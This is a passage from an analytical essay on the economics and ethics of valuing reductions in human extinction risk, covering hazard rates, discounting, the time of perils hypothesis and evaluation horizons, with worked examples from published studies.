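| 1% | 400 million | 21 billion | 147 billion |
| 5% | 667 million | 12 billion | 33 billion |

*Value in life-years, with ρ at 1%.*

A one-off 10% cut in the hazard becomes more valuable as the hazard grows, unless there is no pure time preference (ρ = 0), in which case its value is constant. A lasting 10% cut is worth most when the hazard is slightly above ρ. Its value falls at higher hazards because the remaining 90% will soon end humanity anyway.

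The last column, which comes closest to what Growiec and Prettner have in mind, describes research that will eliminate the hazard completely but takes 50 years. Its value peaks at a hazard of 1% a year and then declines, because humanity is less likely to survive until the research is finished. At 5% a year, the chance of surviving that long is only 8%. A very high hazard is therefore a reason to prefer quick measures to slow ones, though it gives little reason to give up on prevention.

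Whether the paradox holds therefore depends on how long a policy takes to work and on whether it removes a fixed number of percentage points or a share of the risk. Thorstad notes that it may be harder to reduce a risk from 20% to 10% than from 2% to 1%, although both halve it. It may also be easier to take one percentage point off a large risk than off a small one, because the cheapest precautions are still available. The formulas give the value of each reduction, but estimating its cost requires evidence about particular policies.

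### Other catastrophes in the background

No policy is likely to remove every cause of extinction. Let *b* be the yearly hazard from engineered pandemics, say, and *n* the hazard from everything else. Eliminating *b* for good is worth

*Nb* / ((ρ + *n*)(ρ + *n* + *b*))

A larger *b* raises this value, but a larger *n* lowers it, because other catastrophes may destroy the future the policy saved. Growiec and Prettner's claim therefore describes well how the remaining dangers affect the value of eliminating one danger.

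Thorstad shows how much this can matter. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that would lower the risk of a biological extinction by 1%, assuming that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. When Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowered the risk only in the present century, the cost was $35,000 to $100,000. He puts the cost per life-year for the best global health charities at about $100.

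The cost depends heavily on the total risk. At a total risk of 1% per century, it is again $18 to $50 if the reduction is lasting, and $1,800 to $5,000 if the reduction covers one century. Someone who thinks that biological risk is small and total risk is 20% must believe that most of the danger comes from elsewhere, so we would expect removing a small part of the total to achieve little.

Economists have found the opposite effect for disasters that make people poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine two catastrophes that will each halve consumption at a known future date. With an η of 2 and no discounting, a society would give up 33% of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only one, and 40% if the other will happen too.

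The second catastrophe leaves less consumption for the first to destroy, which makes prevention less valuable. It also makes people poorer, so each remaining unit of consumption matters more to them. The second effect outweighs the first when η is above 1, and the two cancel when η is exactly 1. If η is zero, a dollar is worth the same to everyone and only the first effect remains. The working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2014) gives an example of that case with a loss of 60%. Adding a background loss of 50% lowers the sacrifice worth making from 30% of consumption to 20%.

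Counting life-years resembles the case with an η of zero, because a year of life does not become more valuable when fewer years remain. This is why a background risk of extinction makes preventing any one catastrophe less worthwhile, while a background risk of poverty usually makes it more worthwhile. Many disasters fit neither case exactly. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, model pandemics that kill part of the population but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They estimate that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of consumption to avoid such pandemics, and that a good part of this figure is due to the separate threat of economic collapse.

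The cost of prevention also connects the projects. In the example with two catastrophes, society would give up 40% of consumption to prevent either one but only 60% to prevent both, since paying for the first makes the second payment more painful. If each costs 35%, both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, yet preventing one is better than preventing both. Martin and Pindyck apply the same reasoning to seven threats, using numbers they call speculative. The benefit of preventing each threat exceeds the cost, but with an η of 2, society should prevent only five, leaving out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With an η of 4, it should prevent a climate catastrophe but leave out earthquakes, storms and bioterrorism.

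For extinction risks, testing projects one at a time can lead to the reverse mistake. Suppose that ρ is 1% and that two unrelated dangers each carry a hazard of 0.5% a year. Eliminating either one alone is worth 133 billion life-years, but eliminating both is worth 400 billion, because a future saved from one danger is no longer exposed to the other. If each project uses money that could otherwise save 150 billion life-years, both fail when assessed separately, although together they save 400 billion, more than the 300 billion that the money could otherwise save. The effect is much smaller for small projects. Two lasting cuts of 0.01 percentage points are worth only about 0.5% more together than separately, so analysts can safely assess most actual proposals one by one, provided they include all the remaining hazards in the discount rate.

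## Hazards that change over time or are uncertain

The formulas for one-off and lasting reductions assume a known, constant extinction hazard. Nobody knows the real hazard to within a factor of ten, and it may rise or fall as technology changes. Using a single average hazard instead can greatly underestimate the expected length of the future.

### Averaging two hazards

Suppose the hazard is constant, but we think it equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. Humanity lasts 100 years on average in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so its expected future is 5,050 years. Averaging the hazards first gives 0.505% a year, and an expected future of only 198 years.

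The average hazard gives the right chance of extinction next year, but it overstates the danger in later centuries. This is because if humanity is still here in 500 years, the annual hazard was probably 0.01% all along.

| Years from now | Chance of surviving, two possible hazards | Hazard for those who survive | Chance of surviving at a constant 0.505% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.505% | 100% |
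| 100 | 68% | 0.278% | 60% |
| 300 | 51% | 0.058% | 22% |
| 500 | 48% | 0.017% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0.010% | 0.6% |

The third column falls even though the world never becomes safer. The probability of the low hazard rises from 50% to 73% after a century of survival, and to above 99% after five centuries.

In the standard case, the expected burden of extinction is 40 billion DALYs a year with these two possibilities for the later hazard, but 1.6 billion with the average hazard.

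### Weitzman's falling rate

The economist Martin Weitzman made the same point about interest rates in 1998. Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. A dollar due in 200 years is then worth either 13.5 cents today or almost nothing, so its average value is 6.8 cents. A constant rate of 1.3% would give the same value, whereas the average rate of 3% would give a quarter of a cent.

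In general, the constant rate that gives the right value for a benefit at time *t* is

*R*(*t*) = −ln(E[e^(−*rt*)]) / *t*

where E is the average over the possible rates. In the example it is 2.8% for a benefit in ten years, 1.3% for one in 200 years and 1.1% for one in 500. At long delays the high rates contribute almost nothing to the average, so *R*(*t*) falls towards the lowest rate that has any probability.

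In 2001 Weitzman applied this to the opinions of more than 2,000 economists, whose preferred rates averaged about 4% with a standard deviation of about 3%. If the possible rates follow a gamma distribution (a bell-like curve with a long upper tail) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rate for year *t* itself is

μ / (1 + *t*σ²/μ)

His figures give a discount rate of 4% today, 1.2% a century from now and 0.5% after three centuries. The method treats disagreement among economists as uncertainty about one true rate, which is doubtful where they disagree about ethics. The British Treasury also bases its schedule of declining discount rates on uncertainty about future rates.

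Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that we could average future values instead. A dollar invested for 200 years grows to about $7 at 1% and $22,000 at 5%, for an average of $11,000. That is equivalent to growth at a constant rate of 4.7%, and over longer periods the rate rises towards the highest possible rate. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, although economists still disagree about why.

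### When the uncertain rate is a hazard

Gollier's puzzle does not arise for extinction. The chance that anyone will be alive in 200 years is the average of the chances under each possible hazard, so averaging the discount factors is the only correct method.

A higher hazard means there is more risk to remove, but also a shorter expected future. Without pure time preference, these effects cancel if the hazard is constant, so removing a tenth of the coming year's risk is worth a tenth of a year of life for everyone, however high the hazard is. Uncertainty about the level of a constant hazard therefore doesn't change this value.

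With hazards of 1% and 0.01%, an easy mistake is to multiply the average cut, about 0.05 percentage points, by the average future of 5,050 years. The result, about two and a half years, is 25 times too high, because a large risk now and a long future never occur together in this example. The figure of 40 billion DALYs in the standard case avoids this mistake only by assuming that this year's 0.1% chance of extinction provides no evidence about the later hazard.

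Uncertainty can also make the expected length of the future infinite. Suppose every level of risk per century from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 1/(*n* + 1), and the expected number of centuries is ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, which grows without limit even though humanity is certain to die out eventually.

But the total can grow very slowly. If every annual hazard between 0 and 1% is equally likely, the first thousand years contribute 288 expected years, the first million contribute 979 and the first billion 1,670. A constant hazard of 0.5%, the average of that range, gives 200 in total. So if the population is constant, an evaluator who stops counting at any physically plausible date gets a total of ordinary size.

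### The time of perils

A large risk now is compatible with a long future if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis, usually attributed to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that new technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself, and that the risk will fall to a low level if we survive long enough to learn to control it.

Let the hazard be *h*₁ for the next *D* years and *h*₂ after that. The expected future, in years, is

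(1 − e^(−*h*₁*D*))/*h*₁ + e^(−*h*₁*D*)/*h*₂

The first term covers the dangerous period. The second is the chance of surviving that period multiplied by the average survival time afterwards. The value of a one-off reduction in risk is the number of people, times the size of the reduction, times this expected survival time.

| Hazard during the danger, then afterwards | Danger never ends | Ends after 100 years | Ends after 500 years | Ends after 1,000 years |
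|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, then 0.01% | 8 billion | 73 billion | 52 billion | 34 billion |
| 0.1%, then 0.001% | 8 billion | 725 billion | 488 billion | 299 billion |
| 1%, then 0.01% | 0.8 billion | 30 billion | 1.3 billion | 0.8 billion |
| 1%, then 0.001% | 0.8 billion | 295 billion | 6.2 billion | 0.8 billion |

*Value in life-years of cutting the coming year's risk by 0.1 percentage points, for 8 billion people and no pure time preference.*

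If the hazard is 0.1% a year for a century and then falls tenfold, reducing the risk now is worth nine times as much as it would be if the hazard stayed at 0.1%. If the hazard falls a hundredfold, the reduction is worth about ninety times as much. The length of the dangerous period matters less than this later fall when the hazard is 0.1% a year. At 1% a year, the length largely determines the value, because humanity has less than a 1% chance of surviving five centuries.

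These results all depend on rejecting pure time preference. If the rate of pure time preference (ρ) is 1% a year and the hazard is 0.1% a year for the next century, even complete safety afterwards would raise the value of the cut in risk by only 3%.

*High risk, low reward* makes the same calculation in centuries. Thorstad sets the risk at 20% per century during the dangerous period and considers a policy that removes a tenth of this century's risk. If the risk stays constant, the policy is worth a tenth of a century. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% per century, the policy is worth 16 centuries. Its value falls to 8.3 centuries if the period lasts five centuries, 2.8 if ten and 0.4 if twenty. If the risk drops only to 1% per century, the policy is worth just 1.6 centuries even when the period lasts two.

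He compares this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will be over by Monday, it makes sense for her to spend heavily on staying alive. If it will last all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad's formula also shows when a belief in high risk strengthens the case for prevention. If the danger lasts *n* centuries at a risk of *r* per century, nearly all the value of removing a given share of this century's risk is proportional to

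*r*(1 − *r*)^(*n* − 1)

The value of prevention is largest when *r* = 1/*n*, where *r* is the risk per century and *n* is the number of centuries the danger lasts. If the danger lasts two centuries, pessimism raises the value of prevention until the risk reaches 50% per century, but if it lasts ten, only until the risk reaches 10%. His general conclusion that pessimism lowers the value of prevention therefore fails when the danger is short.

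### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad accepts the arithmetic but doubts the hypothesis. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. Taken alone, that reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Someone who expects it to fall needs to explain what will reduce it quickly and by a very large factor.

Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen, and that the improvements we can picture are too small. For example, greater unity would make governments care about everyone, not just their own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to their governments.

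Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) offers a more exact argument, in which economic growth first raises the risk and then lowers it. In his model the risk is proportional to

*C*^ε *H*^(−β)

where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety measures, and ε and β set how strongly each affects the risk. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so the best plan moves ever more workers and research into safety. Under suitable conditions the risk then falls exponentially, and humanity has a real chance of lasting billions of years.

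Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but raises three problems. Pessimists worry mainly about engineered pathogens and AI, which come from new technology rather than from consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also steer one towards it. Finally, the model describes the best possible plan, but countries tend to leave others to pay for a global benefit like safety.

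Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from natural hazards this century at only 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a Mars colony would protect against a hostile AI or a determined group with a pathogen. Settlements around distant stars might be safe, but they are many thousands of years away.

These objections are strongest against anyone who is confident that the danger will end soon, but they don't show that it will continue. One reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's online version of the argument, notes that humanity's long history implies a low risk in the past, so if the risk is high now, it must either stay high or fall again, and neither is obviously more surprising. Another reader answers that the risk could also oscillate or drift, and that a short danger followed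 by very low risk is only one of many possibilities. The first reader concedes that this might justify being between 90% and 99.9% sure that the time of perils hypothesis is false, but no surer.

The difference between those two figures greatly affects the value of prevention. If a hazard of 0.1% a year has a 10% chance of falling to 0.001% after a century, and otherwise stays constant forever, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 80 billion life-years. That is ten times its value under a constant hazard. With a 0.1% chance of the fall, the value is only 9% higher than under a constant hazard, and with a chance of about 1.1% it doubles.

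Other replies concern the risk that remains after the dangerous period ends. If that risk stayed at even 0.01% per century, humanity would have essentially no chance of lasting ten billion years. Another reader finds this absurd, since a larger population spread over more places should be harder to wipe out. Thorstad answers that lasting survival requires the risk to keep falling quickly forever, and that someone has to propose a mechanism for this.

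Humanity has some chance of never dying out if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite number. If the annual hazard starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% a year, the total is 0.1 and the chance of surviving forever is 90%. If it shrinks by only 0.01% a year, the total is 10 and the chance is 1 in 22,000.

In the most detailed mechanism proposed, technology lowers the risk. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop pandemics, local production could let an economy regrow after a disaster, and AI systems that reliably follow human intentions could block hostile ones and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. Once in place, these arrangements might sustain themselves indefinitely. Some proponents put the remaining risk as low as one in a million per century. At that level, a 10% chance of reaching such a state would by itself give an expected future of 10 million years.

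Sceptics reply that a safe AI would have to defeat every hostile one for ever, and that a failure rate of a few per cent per century would cut the expected future back to a few thousand years. Defenders answer that the first systems to spread would control nearly all the available resources, so later rivals would be far too few to defeat them. Thorstad sets the argument from AI aside as too large for his paper, so the paper omits the mechanism that many pessimists rely on most. Nobody has tested any part of the argument, and figures like one in a million are guesses, but a constant 0.1% also rests on a guess, that no such safe state will ever arrive.

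### The Rethink Priorities model

In Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, Muñoz Morán compares these possibilities using a model that combines four paths for the risk with five for the value of each year, giving 20 scenarios.

In the code that accompanies the model, Muñoz Morán (2023) starts every hazard path at 0.223% a year, equivalent to 20% per century. The hazard can stay there, drop to 0.01% after a century, drop to 0.01% but return for a second dangerous century 500 years later, or decline by 0.01% of its level each year. The value of a year can stay constant or grow in proportion to time, its square or its cube, with time counted in centuries. Cubic growth represents settlement spreading through space. In a fifth option for value, it grows by about 3% a year at first and levels off at a million times today's value.

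| Path of the risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Cubic growth | Growth to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 55,000 | 8,600 |
| Two dangerous centuries | 0.007 | 0.7 | 44,000 | 7,000 |
| Slow decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 200 |

*Value of removing one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years, in years of today's world. Quadratic growth omitted.*

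If every year has the same value, the policy is worth 18 times as much under the time of perils as under constant risk. Its value is then 0.009 years, or about 70 million life-years for 8 billion people. If value grows cubically, the policy is worth about 160,000 times as much, because most of the value lies thousands of years ahead and only the safer paths last that long. A second dangerous century lowers the policy's value by only a fifth.

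These results depend heavily on the floor of 0.01% a year, which Muñoz Morán says he chose "for no particular reason". At that rate, humanity would survive for an average of 10,000 years after the danger ends, and its chance of lasting another million years would be about 1 in 10⁴³. A civilisation that had already survived for two million years would face the same odds, which is hard to believe.

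At constant value, the expected future in the time of perils is 8,089 years, and a risk floor ten times lower would raise it to about 80,000. With cubic growth, the value of the future is proportional to 1/*h*₂⁴, where *h*₂ is the floor, so the same change would multiply it by about 10,000. Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value of the future is finite in all the scenarios, but only for a given floor above zero.

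The slow decline barely differs from constant risk in the table because the hazard takes about 7,000 years to halve. The yearly hazards add up to about 22, which gives humanity roughly a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving until the hazard reaches its floor of one in a billion a year. With cubic growth, the future beyond that point makes even this small chance worth about 10²¹ years of today's world. Muñoz Morán's calculations stop at 120,000 years, so they leave this future out. He warns that the cut-off affects the declining path, and here it removes practically all of the value.

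### Another 8,200 years?

One argument for a modest long-run estimate starts from Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk this century. If today's risk can hardly be more than ten times the long-run average, that average must be around 1 in 10,000 a year. On the assumption that the risk stays high for a century, falls to the long-run average over the next and then stays there, humanity has an expected 8,200 more years and about a trillion future births.

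The estimate is very close to Muñoz Morán's 8,089 years, but the agreement is not independent support, because both estimates are based on a time of perils followed by a hazard of 0.01% a year. At that hazard the average survival time is 10,000 years, and the chance of not surviving the time of perils accounts for most of the difference between that figure and the two estimates.

There are three reasons to expect a long-run hazard above zero: existing threats need guarding against indefinitely, science keeps producing new ones, and dangerous technology becomes cheaper and easier to obtain. All three are plausible, but none helps distinguish a hazard of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million. The limit of ten times the average is a judgement about how unusual our century could be, and the natural hazard before modern technology was probably far less than a tenth of Ord's estimate for today.

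The argument also rests on the idea that not knowing the future path of the risk is a reason to use one average value. Weitzman's result shows why this fails. If there is a 10% chance that the long-run hazard is 1 in a million a year, the expected length of the future is about 90,000 years, eleven times the original estimate of 8,200. An evaluator can therefore reject that estimate while still accepting 1 in 10,000 a year as the best single guess at the hazard.

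Even if it is correct, the estimate does little to reduce the calculated burden of extinction. In the standard case, 8,200 years corresponds to 66 billion DALYs a year, eight times the figure at the Stern Review's constant rate of 0.1%. Proponents of the estimate nevertheless use it to argue that existential risk receives too much weight compared with global health.

They add that saving one person today also saves that person's descendants, about 93 people over humanity's expected future. This would greatly raise the value of treating malaria, but it assumes that later births never make up for a lost family line. If population depends mainly on resources and on how many children people want, later generations replace the missing people within a few decades. The standard case holds the population constant, so extinction removes all later lives from the count, while an ordinary death today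 removes none.

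## Where the evaluation horizon ends

Few official evaluations cover even 100 years, let alone 8,200. Most stop after a few decades, which avoids having to estimate the hazard in later centuries. But the cutoff is also a judgement about value, and it can change the estimated loss from extinction as much as a discount rate does.

Valuing a catastrophe requires two time horizons, although people often speak of the horizon as a single date. The event window is the period in which the catastrophe must occur to count, and the consequence window is the period over which the evaluator counts the life lost. If a planner asks what could kill everyone in the next ten years and then adds up the loss over the following thousand, the event window is 10 years and the consequence window is 1,000.

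### How far official evaluations look

Disease statistics cover events in a short period and their consequences over a long one. The Global Burden of Disease study counts deaths one year at a time, but for each death it counts the years lost over the person's whole remaining lifetime.

Budget offices usually stop both counts on the same date. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, typically covers the next 5 or 10 years, depending on the type of spending. It sometimes adds information about later effects, and its long-term projections focus on the next 30 years. These figures cover federal spending and revenue, not lives. The office also aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so a 0.1% chance of disaster would barely affect its estimates.

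In *The Green Book (2026)*, as it stood in February, HM Treasury told British officials to assess infrastructure over 60 years, building refurbishment over 30, and regulations and most other proposals over 10. Officials can agree a longer period with the Treasury for proposals such as vaccination programmes, nuclear waste storage, research and measures against climate change.

| Practice | Event window | Consequence window |
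|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease study | 1 year | remaining lifetime of each person who died |
| US cost estimates for bills | 5 or 10 years | ends on the same date |
| UK regulations | 10 years | ends on the same date |
| UK building refurbishment | 30 years | ends on the same date |
| UK infrastructure | 60 years | ends on the same date |

With a single end date, the later a catastrophe happens, the less of its loss is counted. Over a 60-year period, extinction in year 5 counts as a loss of 55 years of life for the whole population, but extinction in year 55 counts as a loss of only 5. If the risk is small and the same every year, the average counted loss is 30 years, half the length of the period. The default period for regulations is only ten years. A laboratory safety rule that prevents a disaster in year 12 would therefore be assessed as having ten years of costs and no benefit,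 unless officials ask for a longer period.

### The standard case with a time limit

In the standard case extinction can occur only in the coming year, so the event window is fixed and the consequence window can vary.

| Consequence window | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Share of the full value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 160 million | 120 million | 45% |
| 50 years | 400 million | 207 million | 78% |
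| 100 years | 800 million | 253 million | 95% |
| 1,000 years | 8 billion | 267 million | 100% |
| No limit | no limit | 267 million | 100% |

*Expected burden for all people, present and future, in DALYs a year.*

Without discounting, the burden is proportional to the length of the window, so extending it from 20 to 1,000 years multiplies the burden by 50. At a 3% discount rate, the same extension slightly more than doubles the burden, and the years after the first century add only about 13 million DALYs.

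A time window can also reduce the weight given to the future, as a discount rate does. A 3% rate gives the same total burden as counting the next 33 years in full and nothing after, and the Stern Review's 0.1% rate corresponds to a window of 1,000 years. Someone who rejects a 3% rate as unfair to later generations but stops counting after 30 years gives the future slightly less total weight than that rate would.

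### A catastrophe thirty years away

Now move the 0.1% chance of extinction from the coming year to 2056, and suppose there is no risk before then.

| Rule | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year event window | 0 | 0 |
| Both windows end 50 years from now | 160 million | 49 million |
| 50-year event window, then 100 years of losses | 800 million | 103 million |
| No limit on either window | no limit | 108 million |

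*Expected burden in DALYs of a 0.1% chance of extinction in 2056.*

With a 20-year event window, the burden is zero whatever the discount rate and however long the consequence window, so an evaluator using that window has no reason to spend anything on the danger. Discounting at 3% for thirty years removes 59% of the burden, but an evaluator would still notice what remains.

Most evaluators move the window forward every year, which makes their estimates inconsistent over time. From 2026 to 2035, the catastrophe is more than 20 years away, so they count its burden as zero. In 2036 it enters the window, and the burden jumps to 800 million DALYs if they count a century of losses without discounting. This jump is predictable and reflects no new information about the danger.

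Suppose that protection costs $1 billion if work starts now and $10 billion if it starts in 2036. The evaluator refuses to spend the $1 billion now, then willingly spends the $10 billion in 2036. If the work takes 25 years, starting in 2036 is too late for a catastrophe in 2056. A constant discount rate avoids the problem because the discounted burden of the catastrophe grows smoothly as its date approaches. A fixed end date such as 2046 also avoids it, but an evaluator who kept to that date would never count the 2056 catastrophe, and by 2045 would ignore anything more than a year away.

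The best defence of a moving window is that later evaluators can deal with later dangers. This is reasonable for a disease that doctors will be able to treat just as cheaply in 2036, but it fails for dangers that take a long time to prepare for or are much cheaper to prevent early.

### Counting only people now alive

Some evaluators count only people who are alive today. This is also a time limit, but it takes effect gradually as those people die.

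A simple population shows the pattern. Suppose that ages are spread evenly from 0 to 90 and that everyone dies at 90. People then have 45 years left on average, as in the standard case. After *t* years, a share of 1 − *t*/90 of today's people are still alive. If extinction occurs at that point, the loss per person now alive is

(90 − *t*)² / 180

years of life.

| Date of extinction | Today's people still alive | Burden for people alive today | Burden for people alive at that date |
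|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 360 million | 360 million |
| In 10 years | 89% | 284 million | 360 million |
| In 30 years | 67% | 160 million | 360 million |
| In 60 years | 33% | 40 million | 360 million |
| In 90 years | 0% | 0 | 360 million |

*Expected burden in DALYs of a 0.1% chance of extinction at each date, without discounting.*

The burden for people alive today falls by 2.2% a year at first, 3.3% a year after 30 years and 6.7% a year after 60. An evaluator who rejects discounting but counts only people alive today is therefore using something very like a discount rate that rises over time.

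Philosophers call a view "person-affecting" if it gives weight to improving people's lives but little or none to creating more people. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated what preventing extinction is worth on such a view. He assumed a world population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, which leaves 32.5 years per person, or 247 billion life-years in total. This is a little low, because people who have already reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. He set the risk of extinction at 1% over the century, or 0.01% a year, and assumed that spending $1 billion would lower one year's risk from 0.01% to 0.0099%.

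Lewis gave the inputs probability distributions. His model gave an average saving of about 330,000 life-years at a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year (range $1,500 to $26,000). He concluded that preventing extinction would probably not be the best buy on a person-affecting view, since the best global health programmes are cheaper, but that it compared well with extra spending on healthcare in rich countries.

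The mean cost probably makes the spending look worse than it is. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 life-years gives only about $3,000 per life-year. The two figures can differ because averaging costs gives great weight to the cases where the money achieves little. If $1 billion were equally likely to save 600,000 or 60,000 life-years, it would save 330,000 on average, but the cost per life-year would be either $1,667 or $16,667, which averages about $9,200. A donor who wants to save as many life-years as possible on average should use the $3,000 figure.

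The inputs matter even more. The standard case assumes ten times Lewis's yearly risk and 45 years of remaining life, so lowering the risk by a hundredth would save 3.6 million life-years, at about $280 each. Lewis thought his own estimates of the risk and of how easily money reduces it were cautious. One reader added that most work to prevent extinction also prevents smaller disasters, which are more likely and which a person-affecting view counts in full. That reader would not be surprised if this raised the value tenfold.

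On the other hand, Lewis noted that the same spending ten years later would do less for people alive today, 21% less in the simple population above. But he also thought the risk was plausibly lower now than later in the century, which would lower the value of spending now.

Not every person-affecting view fades in this way. Lewis mentions a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years. It will harm people who do not exist yet, and many who hold person-affecting views would still count that harm. On their view, extinction has a burden of 360 million DALYs at any date, as in the last column of the table. Their event window is long, but their consequence window ends with the lifetimes of the people killed, much as it does in disease statistics. Another reader pointed out the difficulty that almost anything we do changes who will later meet and have children. Almost no one alive in the year 3000 would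 have existed if we had acted differently, so anyone who holds this view has to compare numbers of people instead of individuals.

### Do distant forecasts justify stopping?

Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they go, which is probably the most common reason for a short horizon. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic experts, whose accuracy declined towards chance, but stayed above it, about five years ahead. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead, so nobody can measure how accurate such forecasts are.

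This is a good reason to distrust a claim that extinction will occur in 2080, or that a law passed today will prevent it. It gives much less support to a short consequence window. The consequences of extinction are unusually easy to predict, since nobody lives afterwards. Estimating how many people would have lived otherwise is difficult, but evaluators usually handle such uncertainty by averaging over the possibilities. An evaluator who stops counting at 50 years gets the same answer as someone certain that humanity will be gone in year 51, and that certainty is a much more confident forecast than any average.

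A related worry is that the world will end up much the same in the long run whatever we do. In Tarsney's model of this, a donor can spend $1 million either on health in poor countries, gaining 10,000 healthy years, or on preventing extinction. He assumes that all human labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. The share of that labour that $1 million buys would then raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 2 in 100 trillion, a figure he considers far too pessimistic.

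Tarsney counts benefits only from the end of the first thousand years until some event makes the donor's success irrelevant. Humanity may die out anyway, or another civilisation may arise, on Earth or elsewhere, that would have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out. If such events occur at a rate of *r* a year, the chance that the success still matters after *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

If humanity stays on Earth and lives 6 billion healthy years every year, spending on prevention is worth about

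2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion / *r* = 0.00012 / *r*

healthy years. This exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below 0.000000012 a year, or about 1 in 80 million. If humanity instead spreads through space, its resources grow with the cube of time, and the limit rises to 0.000135 a year, or about 1 in 7,400. The pessimistic inputs matter a great deal. If $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system one day supports a hundred times as much wellbeing as today, prevention is the better choice at any rate below 0.6% a year, even without settling other stars.

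Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. He thinks it would be overconfident to give space settlement less than a 1 in 1,000 chance or, if settlement happens, to give less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is at most one in a million. With both chances set at 1 in 1,000, prevention is worth about 47 times as much as the health programme. He concludes that the challenge is serious but "not fatal" to the view that the far future should guide our choices. He also worries that the case for this view may depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people are unwilling to act on.

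Even a high *r* would not justify stopping on a particular date, because the effect fades gradually, as it would under a discount rate. For extinction, most of this fading is already in the calculation, since the extinction hazard, *h*, covers the chance that humanity dies out later anyway. The only addition is the rate of replacement by another civilisation, which Tarsney thinks it safe to assume is no more than one in a million a year. Adding that to a hazard of 0.1% lowers the burden in the standard case from 8 billion DALYs to 7.99 billion. Washing out is a stronger objection to reforms of laws and institutions, which later governments can reverse.

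### Limited mandates and people who do not exist yet

An official may also stop early because the job requires it. British appraisals count only residents of the United Kingdom, who make up less than 1% of the world's population. This reduces the standard burden for people now alive from 360 million DALYs to about 3 million.

Such a mandate determines what an official should report, but it doesn't change how much extinction would destroy. If every government counted only its own residents, each would be willing to pay only for its own small share of the benefit, and together they would spend too little. Mandates also allow longer horizons than people tend to assume. The Congressional Budget Office reports effects in later decades when budget committees need them to enforce their rules, and HM Treasury already expects to agree longer evaluation periods for nuclear waste.

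The view that we owe nothing to people who do not exist yet is a moral one, so better forecasts or wider mandates cannot answer it. Governments do not generally accept it. The UK government's *Forthcoming change*, a notice on the appraisal of transport schemes, calls pure time preference hard to defend for schemes that last more than 50 years and affect generations "who are not yet living". A commenter on Lewis's estimate adds that caring only about the living may be self-defeating. If each generation looks after only people alive in its own time, every generation inherits dangers that an earlier one could have removed, and all of them would do better by cooperating.

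Both replies concern people who will be alive whatever we decide about the road or the danger. They justify a long event window but don't show that extinction is worse because it prevents people from being born. That depends on whether an extra life has value in itself. Someone who is unsure could average the two answers, weighting each by its probability. With a 10% chance that future people count fully and a hazard of 0.1%, the burden is about 1.1 billion DALYs a year, three times the figure for the living alone. Philosophers disagree about whether we should treat moral doubt this way.

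### Catastrophes from which population may recover

The consequence window also affects how extinction compares with disasters that leave survivors. Parfit asked readers to imagine a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and another that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was a far greater loss than the step from 0% to 99%, because only extinction prevents all later generations.

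His argument assumes that the survivors would rebuild the population. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test this assumption in three models of how many children people have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and a higher income, so people have more children until the population returns to its old level. In a second model, social norms determine family size. Survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, so a population that falls by half remains half as large as it would otherwise have been.

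The third, the Barro-Becker model, is the standard economic account of modern fertility. When workers are scarce, wages rise, so parents can afford more children but give up more income for the time they spend raising them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the population partly recovers from a loss of less than 13%. After a larger loss, fertility falls so much that the long-run population loss is proportionally larger than the original one.

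| Consequence window | Extinction | Half die, recovery over 100 years | Half die, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 160 million | 72 million | 80 million |
| 50 years | 400 million | 150 million | 200 million |
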